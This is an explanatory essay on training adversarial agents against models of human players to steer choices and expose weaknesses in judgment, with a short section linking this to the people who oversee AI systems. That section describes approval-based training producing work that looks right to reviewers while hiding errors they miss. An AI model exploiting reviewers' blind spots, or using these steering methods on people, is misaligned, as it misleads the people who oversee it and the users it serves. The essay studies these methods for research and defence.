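# Using Trained Adversarial Agents to Find Weaknesses in Human Judgment

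## Using an adversary to find weaknesses in human judgment

Adversarial testing of human judgment is a method in which a computer program, called an adversary, learns by trial and error to push people towards choices that an experimenter has fixed in advance. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes the general method and tests it on simple choices between two options, a task where people must hold back a habitual response, and a game of trust played for money. Researchers hope that whatever the program exploits is a real weakness in how people judge, perhaps one that no psychologist had thought to look for. If so, the method might also help protect the people who check and approve the work of AI systems. Both hopes depend on several assumptions, which a very simple game can show.

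### The two-button game

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, designed the game for a competition among researchers. A player makes 100 choices between two options and, after each choice, sees only whether the chosen option gave a reward. A reward schedule determines whether the left option, the right option, both or neither carries a reward on each trial. The schedule must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. Within that limit, its designer tries to get the player to choose one option, the target, as often as possible.

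Players know much less than this. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), the players' task was to collect as many rewards as possible, each worth one cent, and nobody told them that the two sides held equal numbers of rewards.

The steering rate (called "bias" in the papers) is the share of choices that go to the target. Since the two sides hold the same number of rewards, a rate of 50% means the schedule has had no effect. People chose the target 70% of the time on average against the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained.

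A schedule can split rewards evenly between the two sides and still make one look better, because players learn from the rewards they find. A reward on a button that nobody presses counts towards the 25 but doesn't influence the player. The schedule can therefore favour the target by placing rewards there when the player is likely to press it, and placing rewards on the other side when the player is unlikely to press that one. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that the effect also reinforces itself, because the less often players try the disfavoured side, the more of its rewards they miss, and the worse it looks when they go back to it.

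### The player as an environment to control

The adversary finds its schedule through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by acting and receiving a score. A state is the information the agent has at a given moment. An action is what it does next, a reward is the score it then receives, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* gives the example of a rat in a box with a light above a trough. "Light on" is a state, visiting the trough is an action, and the sugar solution is the reward. A good policy is to visit the trough when the light comes on.

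In the two-button game there are two learners, and each is the other's environment. The player learns about the buttons. The adversary learns about the player, and in the set-up of Dezfouli and colleagues its parts were these:

- The state was a summary of the player's choices and results so far, together with the trial number and the count of rewards already placed on each side.
- The action was one of four: pay on the left, on the right, on both or on neither.
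- The reward was a point whenever the player pressed the target. (The player's cents are a separate matter; to the adversary they are only a means.)
- The policy was a neural network that estimated how many points each of the four actions would bring in the long run.

The software around the adversary enforced the budget. It stopped assigning rewards to a side once that side had received 25. If the number of rewards a side was still due equaled the number of trials left, the software assigned a reward to that side on every remaining trial.

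This problem calls for reinforcement learning rather than a simpler rule because the trials depend on each other. A reward on trial 10 changes what the player does from trial 11 onward, and it leaves the adversary one fewer reward to assign later. A closed-loop adversary adjusts to the player's choices as they happen, while an open-loop adversary follows a plan that ignores them.

Training an adversary takes more practice than any laboratory could arrange with human players. Dezfouli and colleagues tested candidate adversaries after as many as 900,000 training iterations. The adversary therefore trains against a surrogate model, a program that researchers fit to records of ordinary human play to predict a player's next choice. People play against the adversary only after it has been trained.

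### The simplest model of a player

Q-learning is about the simplest surrogate one could use. It keeps a single number for each button, the value Q, which is a running estimate of what that button pays. After each press the model moves the value of the pressed button part of the way towards the result:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (R − Q(old))

R is 1 if the button gave a reward and 0 if it did not. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much one result changes the estimate. The other button's value stays the same because the player learned nothing about it.

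If a button has a value of 0.5 and the player's learning rate is 0.2, a reward raises the value to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Without a reward, the value falls to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A second formula, the softmax rule, turns the two values into a probability of choosing button A over button B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B))))

The parameter β is the inverse temperature. When β is zero, the player chooses between the two buttons at random, and as β increases, the player chooses the button with the higher value more reliably. If β is 5 and the buttons have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the exponent is −1 and the player picks the better button 73% of the time.

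Researchers developed these rules for purposes other than building adversaries. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* fitted them to people's choices between pairs of stimuli for money, on the grounds that basic Q-learning accounts well for such choices in humans and other primates. *Distinct roles of striatal direct and indirect pathways in value-based decision making* used the same two-option form for animals choosing left or right.

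The two formulas also show how steering works. Suppose the target's value is 0.6 and the other button's is 0.4, and the schedule places a reward on both. The player has a 73% chance of pressing the target and collecting its reward, which raises the target's value to 0.68 and the chance of another target press to 80%. In that case, the schedule has also used one of the 25 rewards it must assign to the other button, without the player seeing it. There is a 27% chance that the player presses the other button and finds the reward there, which raises that button's value to 0.52 and lowers the chance of a target press to 60%. Rewarding both buttons gets safer as the target's lead grows, but building that lead uses up target rewards that the schedule will need later. Training an adversary means working out this trade-off over 100 trials.

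Working out by hand which reward schedule best steers a player's choices is impractical. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place 25 rewards among 100 trials on each of two sides, counting only fixed schedules, which don't depend on what the player does. Dan and Loewenstein compared three approaches on a simulated Q-learner. A common-sense schedule, with all the target side's rewards at the start and all the other side's at the end, steered 55% of choices to the target. The best fixed schedule from a computer search reached 64%, and a neural network that set each trial's rewards based on earlier choices reached 70%.

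These figures describe a simulated player that, unlike people, follows the formulas exactly. Q-learning stores one number per button, so it cannot represent a pattern in time, such as a reward on every third press. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues built a schedule around such patterns because they suspected that people are drawn to them. It worked well enough for them to suggest that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. Dezfouli and colleagues modeled human players more flexibly with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a compressed memory of earlier trials and can learn habits that nobody programmed into it.

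### Why let a program do the searching

Research on biases has mostly depended on someone first suspecting a particular bias. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais suspected that people do not weigh risks as expected utility theory requires, and he devised two choices to show it. The first is between a sure million dollars and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. People tend to choose the sure million in the first and the 10% chance of five million in the second. Together, these choices violate the theory.

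To find weaknesses in human judgment, an optimizer needs only a model of how people choose and a target. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) ran an adversarial search over a neural network that predicts choices between lotteries. The search found both known and new violations of expected utility theory. When the new ones were tested on new participants, they occurred at rates similar to those for Allais's own example.

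The motto of Dezfouli and colleagues is "What I cannot efficiently break, I cannot understand." Using a model to steer people's choices is a harder test of the model than predicting their ordinary behaviour. A model can predict ordinary behaviour well for shallow reasons, for instance because people mostly repeat their last choice. To steer people, it has to predict correctly what they would do in deliberately arranged situations. Dan and Loewenstein had already proposed steering as a way to compare models of choice, and *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that it works. In computer vision, tiny optimized changes to a picture had also exposed flaws in image classifiers that ordinary accuracy scores never showed.

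The search is automatic in that the experimenter does not have to guess the flaw beforehand, but the experimenter still chooses the task, which limits what can be found. In the two-button game, the adversary can find only weaknesses that show up in how people press the two buttons, and only those that the surrogate reproduces.

The practical motive comes from AI safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight of AI systems "bottoms out in human judgement", and they think the human is fast becoming the weak link. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgments at every stage of alignment training, yet hardly anyone has examined the properties of those judgments. When raters score a model's answers, the scores become its training signal. *Cognitive Science*,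 a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the ways systematic error can enter that signal.

Ordinary training may already be searching for weaknesses in human judgment unintentionally. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. This argument is based on how training works, not on an experiment with reviewers. If it is right, a laboratory adversary does the same search deliberately and in a form researchers can inspect.

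### Five links from a button game to human judgment

Pressing buttons for cents is very different from reviewing an AI system's code. Findings from the first task apply to the second only if five claims hold, and evidence for one claim is often no evidence for the next.

1. The surrogate model predicts people even on unusual inputs. Researchers fit it to ordinary play, and the adversary then drives the game into situations that ordinary play seldom reached. Models tend to lose accuracy there, a problem known as covariate shift. Dezfouli and colleagues give it as one reason why an adversary might fail with people, and they kept their networks small to limit it.

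2. The optimizer finds a weakness in the surrogate. This is the cheapest claim to check, since simulated players cost almost nothing: Dezfouli and colleagues ran each candidate adversary for the two-button game against the surrogate 2,000 times and kept the best. A high steering rate at this stage is a fact about the model only. The search will use a quirk of the network as readily as a habit that real players have.

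3. The weakness transfers to people. Simulations already give some reason to worry. When Dan and Loewenstein took a fixed schedule optimized for a different model of choice, called CATIE, and tried it on a Q-learner, it steered only 53% of choices, slightly worse than the common-sense schedule. So a wrong model can be less use than no model. Failure with human players is also hard to interpret, because people who resist steering and a surrogate that describes them badly produce the same low number.

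4. The weakness reflects a general flaw in judgment. A steering rate of 70% is compatible with bad judgment, but also with sensible judgment on evidence that somebody has rigged. And a flaw that appears only over 100 quick choices for a cent each would hardly matter to someone auditing an AI system. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that their adversaries' strategies can be seen as distilled generalizations of the familiar cognitive biases, and they leave the actual relationship to future research. The button game cannot settle this alone. It would take the same weakness turning up in other tasks, at other stakes and in other people.

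5. Knowing about the weakness helps defenders more than attackers. Dezfouli and colleagues expect such knowledge to help people detect and perhaps avoid manipulation. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency that led the work, the lead researcher repeated the point and also called for governance to prevent misuse. Neither statement comes with a test of a defence, whereas a trained adversary that steers people is already a working attack, at least on its own game. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, go a step further towards protection. They fitted very small networks to human choices and found that, in the two-option task, an adversary changed how the model responded to unrewarded choices and left its response to rewarded ones alone. They propose watching for shifts of this kind as an early warning, before any change in behaviour becomes visible.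 The person who receives the warning would still have to judge better because of it, and that needs an experiment of its own.

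## Deciding when a steered choice is an error

Anyone who uses an adversary to look for flaws in judgment has to decide first what counts as a flaw. A high steering rate is not enough to show one, because an opponent who controls the evidence can steer a perfect reasoner too. Resistance to steering isn't a sign of good judgment either. In the two-button game, a player who tosses a coin before every press will choose the target about half the time, whatever schedule the adversary uses. This player resists steering only because they never learn from the rewards, so they would also never come to prefer the better button in an ordinary game where one is rewarded more often.

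### How to steer a perfect reasoner

Take a player who has pressed left 8 times and found 5 rewards, and has pressed right 3 times and found none. Suppose she handles probability perfectly and believes that each button pays at some fixed rate. Suppose also that she began with a uniform prior, meaning that she thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a simple estimate for each button. She adds 1 to the number of rewards, adds 2 to the number of presses, and divides:

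Left: (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.6

Right: (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.2

She keeps pressing the left button, which is the correct choice even with 89 presses left. Given what she has seen, there is only a 2.6% chance that the right button gives a reward more than 60% of the time. If we assume the left button's rate is exactly 0.6, learning the right button's exact rate without using any presses would gain her less than 0.2 of a reward on average over the rest of the game. Trying the right button once would lose her 0.4 of a reward on average.

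But the schedule may have assigned just as many rewards to the right button. If five of them fell on trials when she pressed left, she never saw those five. She calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that each button gives rewards at a fixed rate, which is reasonable if nobody has mentioned an opponent.

Knowing about the opponent would not necessarily make her safe. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He designs the inquiry (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run), but he must report all the results honestly.

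Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no inquiry the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfectly informative one she convicts 30. The prosecutor's best design is an inquiry that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. Now 60 defendants have a result pointing to guilt, and half of them are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60 defendants while knowing that 70 are innocent, and while knowing exactly what the prosecutor designed the inquiry to do. (At 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts. If the inquiry implicated 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would have a positive reason to convict and would still convict 59.)

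Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and the prosecutor can arrange everything else. Her beliefs meet that requirement because she puts guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. The inquiry doesn't change how often she is right. She would decide 70 of 100 cases correctly by acquitting everyone, and she also decides 70 correctly with the prosecutor's inquiry (30 convictions and 40 acquittals). She has no better rule available, so her reasoning contains no error to correct, and only a better inquiry would help her.

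The scheme requires no lies, but it works only if the prosecutor is bound by his design. If he could choose what to report after seeing the evidence, he would always report guilt and the judge would ignore him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, in general, a sender gains from binding himself in advance if and only if his best inquiry involves chance. The adversary in the two-button game is similarly bound, because it assigns the rewards before each press and the software delivers them as assigned.

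### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure of a strategy's weakness that doesn't depend on whether the player reasoned badly. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other, and the value of the game is the average payoff when both sides play that way. The exploitability of a strategy is how much an opponent who plays the best reply to it gains above that value. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the same quantity from the player's side as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff.

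In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the equilibrium is to show each hand a third of the time, and the value is zero. Suppose a player shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always shows the same hand can expect, per round:

- with rock: 0 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 0
- with paper: 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 0.25
- with scissors: −1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = −0.25

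Constant paper is the best reply, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 a round.

But an opponent who always plays paper takes a risk, because anyone who notices can switch to scissors and win a full point a round. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in poker, notes that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. A trained adversary can do no better than a best response to its surrogate, so it has the same weakness. Its result with real people is therefore a lower limit on how exploitable they are, since a better-informed opponent might exploit them further. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) distinguishes exploitability, which assumes a fully rational opponent, from "gain", which is what a given strategy wins from an imperfect player.

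The two-button game isn't zero-sum, because the player wants cents and the adversary is trained to get presses on the target. It would be zero-sum if the adversary were trained only to keep the player's earnings down, and the value of that game would be 25 rewards. A player who tosses a coin expects 25 rewards against any schedule, since each of the 50 rewards has an even chance of being on the button they press. An adversary that rewards both buttons at once, on 25 trials, gives every player exactly 25. A player's exploitability is how far the worst possible schedule would push their expected earnings below 25.

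A player who presses the target on all 100 trials also collects exactly 25 rewards. The adversary has steered this player completely, yet the player earns as much as they would by tossing a coin. A high steering rate doesn't necessarily mean harm, so a study should measure players' earnings separately. Even a loss of earnings doesn't prove bad reasoning, because any player who learns from results, unlike one who tosses a coin, can fall into a trap built around that learning.

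### Four standards for an error

Most research on cognitive biases judges people by coherence, which requires their beliefs to obey the laws of probability and their preferences to be consistent with one another. The usual argument for this standard is that incoherence lets other people take your money. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who has an offer of contract A. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges him $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, so he ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less. A similar trick, known as a Dutch book, works on beliefs. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, has paid $1.20 for a certain dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how a bookmaker can use betting odds that break the axioms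 of probability to guarantee the bettor a loss like this one.

This sounds much like what a trained adversary does, but *Money-Pump Arguments* also requires that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the victim lacks, because losing to someone who knows more needn't be irrational. The two-button game fails this condition because the adversary knows where all the rewards are and the player doesn't. A steering rate of 70% is therefore not evidence of incoherence. Button presses could hardly provide such evidence anyway, since almost any sequence of presses makes sense under some belief about how the machine works. An adversary meant to find incoherence must not rely on information hidden from the player. It could, for instance, offer lotteries with the odds shown on the screen, as in the search by Mullainathan and Rambachan.

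The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues think coherence is the wrong test. They judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) give the example of someone who sees a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. This person is coherent, but a similar belief held by South Africa's government led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who sees a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent but far closer to the truth.

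Arkes and colleagues also reviewed 107 articles for real money pumps and found no case of anyone repeatedly losing money through circular preferences. They then looked at preference reversals, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but asks a higher price for the one they rejected. When experimenters traded against these reversals, people mostly stopped making them. In one experiment the rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

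This is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 1,036 articles their search on reversals found, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything, so few researchers seem to have tried to exploit anyone, which is what an adversary is trained to do. The participants in those trading experiments could also see that they were losing money, whereas players of the two-button game don't see the rewards they miss and so don't learn that they are losing out.

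For an ecological rationalist, a flaw is a habit that does badly in the situations people really face. Repeating choices that were rewarded works well nearly everywhere, so doing badly in an artificial game built to punish it doesn't make it a flaw. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) argues that coherence norms apply in "small worlds", where the decision maker knows every possible outcome in advance. The two-button game is a small world for the experimenter, but not for a player who knows neither the 25-reward rule nor that there is an opponent.

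Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, warns of a tendency to see biases even where there are none. A trained adversary could make this problem worse. In one test, people read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, and most then rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although in probability theory it can't be. Gigerenzer replies that "probable" has other meanings in ordinary English, such as "plausible". The effect largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and feminists. An adversary free to choose the wording would choose the ambiguous version, and the experimenter would record a misunderstanding as a flaw in judgment.

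Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who devised the Linda problem, called this "normative agnosticism" in 1996 and argued that the fault lay in people's minds. For present purposes, a better answer seems to be that some real environments do contain opponents, such as the advertisers, confidence tricksters and politicians Dezfouli and colleagues mention. A reviewer who checks the output of a system trained to win reviewers' approval may be in such an environment every working day. A habit that fails there is a flaw by Gigerenzer's own standard.

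Resource rationality takes the cost of thinking into account. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of deciding as the one that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

over all the methods a human brain can carry out. Someone who wants to win at least $5 might take the second of seven gambles, because all its prizes are above $5, without reading the other five. That may be the best policy once reading has a price. In the two-button game, suppose that watching closely for patterns would find three more rewards. That is three cents in return for concentrating through a hundred presses, and a player who doesn't bother may have made the right decision. A flaw by this standard is a choice that the player could have improved at no greater cost.

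The difficulty is that a modeller can keep adjusting the assumed limits until any behaviour looks optimal. Lieder and Griffiths do revise these limits when a model predicts badly, and they describe their approach as a tool for building models, not as a new norm for judging people. The explanation can still be tested. If steering drops when each reward is worth a dollar instead of a cent, inattention was probably a sensible way to save effort. If it doesn't, the modeller needs some other limit to explain the steering. Gigerenzer's deeper objection is that nobody can calculate an optimum in a world whose possibilities they don't know. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to do the calculation, because evolution and experience have mostly done it for them. That may be true in familiar situations, but it is less reassuring when an optimizer has picked a situation because familiar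 habits fail in it.

The last standard lets the person decide whether their own choice was an error. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, counts behaviour as rational for someone if they would not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The analysis may not add new facts, so regretting a bet because it lost does not make the bet irrational. The judge meets this standard because she would convict the same 60 people after seeing the whole calculation.

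Suppose two people make the choices that Allais predicted, and a theorist explains to them why those choices conflict with expected utility theory. One understands and wants to change their answers. The other doesn't follow the explanation and sees no reason to change. By Gilboa's definition, only the one who understood was irrational, an odd consequence that he accepts. A defender of coherence would say that both made the same mistake and one of them hasn't noticed. Gilboa answers that his definition separates behaviour that education can change from behaviour that will persist.

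The ban on new facts is the main difficulty for adversarial studies. "The other button had 25 rewards too" is a new fact, so a player's regret on hearing it is not evidence about their reasoning. An experimenter would have to show players their own presses and results first, ask whether they would play the same way again, and only then reveal the reward schedule. Simulation can't replace this interview, because an experimenter can't ask a surrogate model whether it regrets its choices.

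### What to fix before anyone plays

A player who stays on the left with estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 makes no error under any of these standards. To show that people do make errors under one of them, researchers need to settle four matters before they see any results, because they could easily adjust all four afterwards until a flaw appears.

Whether a steered choice is an error depends partly on the target behaviour. The two-button game can show influence much more easily than error, because pressing left is not wrong in itself. Dezfouli and colleagues had a clearer target in their second task, where participants press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, so pressing for the rare shape is a mistake under the task's rules. In their third task, a trust game, one adversary aimed at a fair split of the money, so even a large steering effect may be harmless or welcome.

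The adversary must also be limited in how it assigns rewards. Otherwise, it could reward only the target button, and players would be right to choose it. Requiring 25 rewards for each button prevents this, but the adversary can still hide rewards by assigning them to a button when the player is unlikely to press it. A stricter design could show players after each press whether the other button would have given a reward. Any remaining steering would then have to come from how players use what they have seen.

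The ideal-learner benchmark uses a simulated player that reasons perfectly from the information given to the human players. The experimenter runs the adversary against this player and records how often it chooses the target. That rate shows how often the rigged evidence can lead a player to the target without any flaw in reasoning.

The result depends heavily on what the ideal learner knows. The player described earlier had 5 rewards from 8 presses on the left and none from 3 on the right. If she knows that each side has exactly 25 rewards and believes they are placed at random, she should now switch to the right. The left has 20 rewards unaccounted for over the 92 trials on which she hasn't seen that side, or 22% a trial, while the right has all 25 unaccounted for over 97 trials, or 26%. Because the same evidence supports opposite choices depending on whether she knows the rule, researchers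 have to decide what to tell the players and give the ideal learner the same information.

The ideal learner needs to be tested against an adversary trained on it, as well as the one trained to steer people. Dezfouli and colleagues found that an adversary trained on their model of human players steered a simulated Q-learner to the target only 55% of the time, while one trained on Q-learners did so 73% of the time. A low success rate against the ideal learner might likewise mean only that the adversary was trained on a different kind of learner. Training an adversary on the ideal learner would show how far a perfect reasoner can be steered.

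Finally, the study needs a control group that faces an unoptimized opponent with the same budget. Dezfouli and colleagues had no such group in the two-button game and instead compared the result with the 50% that equal rewards "might naively" imply. If the target is always the left button, people who already prefer the left will look steered. Choosing the target at random for each player fixes that problem, but many tasks have no natural baseline. In the key-pressing task, participants made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, while a control group given the rare shapes in random order made 9.5, a difference of only 2.2.

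A study needs the control group to measure how far the adversary shifts people's choices, and the ideal learner to estimate how much of that shift the rigged evidence alone would cause. Suppose people choose the target 70% of the time against the adversary and 50% against a random schedule, while the ideal learner's rates are 63% and 50%. The adversary has moved people by 20 percentage points. Rigged evidence alone would account for 13 of those points, and the other 7 might reflect a flaw in judgment.

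## Building a model of the person for the adversary to train against

An adversary trains on a surrogate because people can't play enough games. For the two-button game, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings and scored the adversary at nine points in each training run, for a total of 162 candidates. Scoring each candidate over 2,000 games took 324,000 games, not counting training games. Playing those games with people would have cost about $130,000 at the study's base fee of 40 cents a participant. The final adversary played against 157 people.

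Researchers can often fit a surrogate to existing records, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with data on 484 players from Dan and Loewenstein's earlier work. They can also train several adversaries against the same surrogate. In the trust game, one adversary tried to keep as much money as possible, and another, trained against the same surrogate, tried to even out the two players' earnings.

### A small network that predicts the next choice

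The surrogate in all three tasks was a recurrent neural network with a handful of gated recurrent units. Each unit stores one number, and together these numbers are the network's memory of the game so far. On every trial, the network receives the player's last action, the reward that followed, and what is now on the screen. It updates the stored numbers and turns them into a probability for each possible next action, using the same softmax rule as Q-learning.

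The updating resembles Q-learning too. Another way to write the Q-learning rule is

Q(new) = (1 − α) × Q(old) + α × R

and a gated unit mixes old and new in the same manner:

h(new) = (1 − z) × h(old) + z × c

Here h is the stored number, c is a proposed replacement, and the gate z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the replacement to use. The network recalculates z and c on every trial from the latest events and all its stored numbers, whereas α stays fixed for the whole game. The network can therefore learn that people change their minds quickly in some circumstances and slowly in others.

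Fitting the network means adjusting its weights until it gives high probabilities to the choices people really made. The quantity to minimize is the loss:

L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

Θ stands for all the network's weights. The first sum runs over the players n and the second over the trials t that each player completed. Player n took action aₙₜ on trial t, and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability the network gave that action from the player's real history up to that point. A trial adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gave 80% to the button the player pressed, and 1.61 if it gave 20%. A model that always gives 50% to each button scores 0.69 a trial, so a useful surrogate has to average less than that.

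A network with too many units or too much training starts to memorize chance patterns in its data. Dezfouli and colleagues guarded against this with 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the network on nine, tested its predictions on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They compared networks of 3, 5, 8 and 10 units and chose 10 for the two-button game, 8 for the key-pressing task and 3 for the trust game. Ten was the largest size they tried, so the comparison doesn't show that ten units were enough for the two-button game.

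They then fitted a network of the chosen size to all the data and froze its weights. During the adversary's training, this network, the surrogate, makes the choices in place of a person. When a real person plays, the person makes the choices, and the surrogate only takes in their presses and results. The adversary uses the surrogate's stored numbers as a summary of what the person has learned. A bad surrogate can therefore lead the adversary to learn the wrong tactics in training and then give it a wrong summary of the player during the game.

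The choice of records also determines which people the surrogate describes. For the key-pressing task, Dezfouli and colleagues kept only participants with fewer than 32 errors and applied the same cut-off when they tested the adversary, so their result is about fairly attentive people.

### From two parameters to seventy billion

The model of the person that an adversary trains against has to be flexible enough to capture habits nobody has thought of, but researchers also need enough data to fit it. It helps if they can interpret the fitted model, because an adversary's tactic may exploit either a human habit or a quirk of the network, and an interpretable model gives them some chance of telling which before recruiting players.

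Q-learning is the easiest model to interpret and fit because it has only two parameters, but people don't follow it closely. An adversary trained on simulated Q-learners steered the surrogate fitted to human data to the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that surrogate.

CATIE, another hand-built model, is named for its parts: contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. On each trial it may explore at random, repeat its last choice (inertia), or choose as if a recent change in payoffs will continue (trend). Otherwise it picks the option with the highest contingent average, which is the average payoff on earlier trials that followed the same recent pattern of results. Suppose a button pays 1 on every second press and nothing on the others. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2 ends up valuing the button at 0.56 just after a reward and 0.44 just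 after a miss, so its estimate is lowest when the next press is certain to pay. A contingent average based only on the last result is 1 after a miss and 0 after a reward, which is correct both times.

*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) concludes that people follow sequences of outcomes most of the time and sometimes respond to trends. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Plonsky and Erev then proposed CATIE, which explains the same findings with less demand on working memory. Each mechanism in CATIE has a plain meaning, but somebody had to think of each one, so an adversary that trains on the model can only exploit habits that psychologists have already described.

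Recurrent networks remove that limit. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, compared models on 965 people who chose among four doors with slowly changing rewards. A recurrent network predicted 72.3% of choices and Q-learning 68.2%. A third model, a network that saw past choices but no rewards at all, predicted 69.9%. This is awkward for anyone building an adversary for the two-button game, where rewards are the adversary's only means of influence. A surrogate can evidently beat Q-learning at prediction while ignoring the one thing the adversary controls. (Participants in that study had no money riding on their performance, which may have made them less attentive to rewards.)

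Small networks can predict well. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted separate networks to individual animals and people and found that networks of one to four units often predicted better than classical models. In three human tasks, networks of 5 to 20 units did best. Even a network of one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in a classical model, so it needs more data. It took 500 to 3,000 trials from a single subject to overtake the classical models, while a player of the two-button game provides 100.

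Ji-An and colleagues got round this by training a large network on data from all subjects, then training a tiny one for each subject to reproduce the large network's probabilities. For one typical mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Dezfouli and colleagues used a simpler method, fitting a single network to all players, which has to infer the type of player from the early presses.

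With a single unit, the network's whole state is one number, the strength of the current preference. Ji-An and colleagues plot how much that number changes against its starting value, for each choice and result. Q-learning would produce a particular shape on this plot, so departures from it are easy to see. They found that both the learning rate and the tendency to repeat choices vary with the current preference. A ten-unit surrogate is harder to inspect because ten numbers can't all be shown on one two-dimensional plot.

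*Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (Ger, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to estimate a person's learning rate and choice randomness on each trial from how they play. These estimates are as easy to interpret as Q-learning's parameters, but they can change from trial to trial. The network predicted people's choices better than ordinary fitted Q-learning but worse than a network with no built-in theory.

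Centaur is at the other extreme. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, trial by trial, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total. The training used the same kind of loss as above, but counted only the words that recorded a human choice.

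For participants excluded from its training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These losses correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of 64% and 57%, respectively. Centaur also predicted choices in experiments it wasn't trained on, including a game with three options after training on similar games with two. This is useful to an adversary's designer because modeling people on a new task may require only a description of the task in words, with no new data.

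Speed is a problem, however. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that Centaur needs about 30 minutes to simulate one participant in a common two-stage choice task, which a person finishes in about 20. Even at three minutes a game, the 324,000 games that Dezfouli and colleagues used for scoring would take nearly two years if Centaur played them one after another. Smaller versions may solve this. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models on the same data, and one with 0.6 billion parameters matched a reproduction of Centaur. On new experiments, though, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the 14 beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices.

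### When the adversary leaves the data behind

Two buttons and two possible results allow over a million different histories in the first ten trials (4^10 = 1,048,576), and 484 players can supply at most 484 of them. A surrogate therefore nearly always has to generalize from similar histories. This works when the records contain them, but an adversary may reward one button in a pattern that no ordinary schedule contains, or withhold rewards for longer than any recorded player experienced. For such histories, the network still produces a confident-looking probability, even though there are no human choices to check it against.

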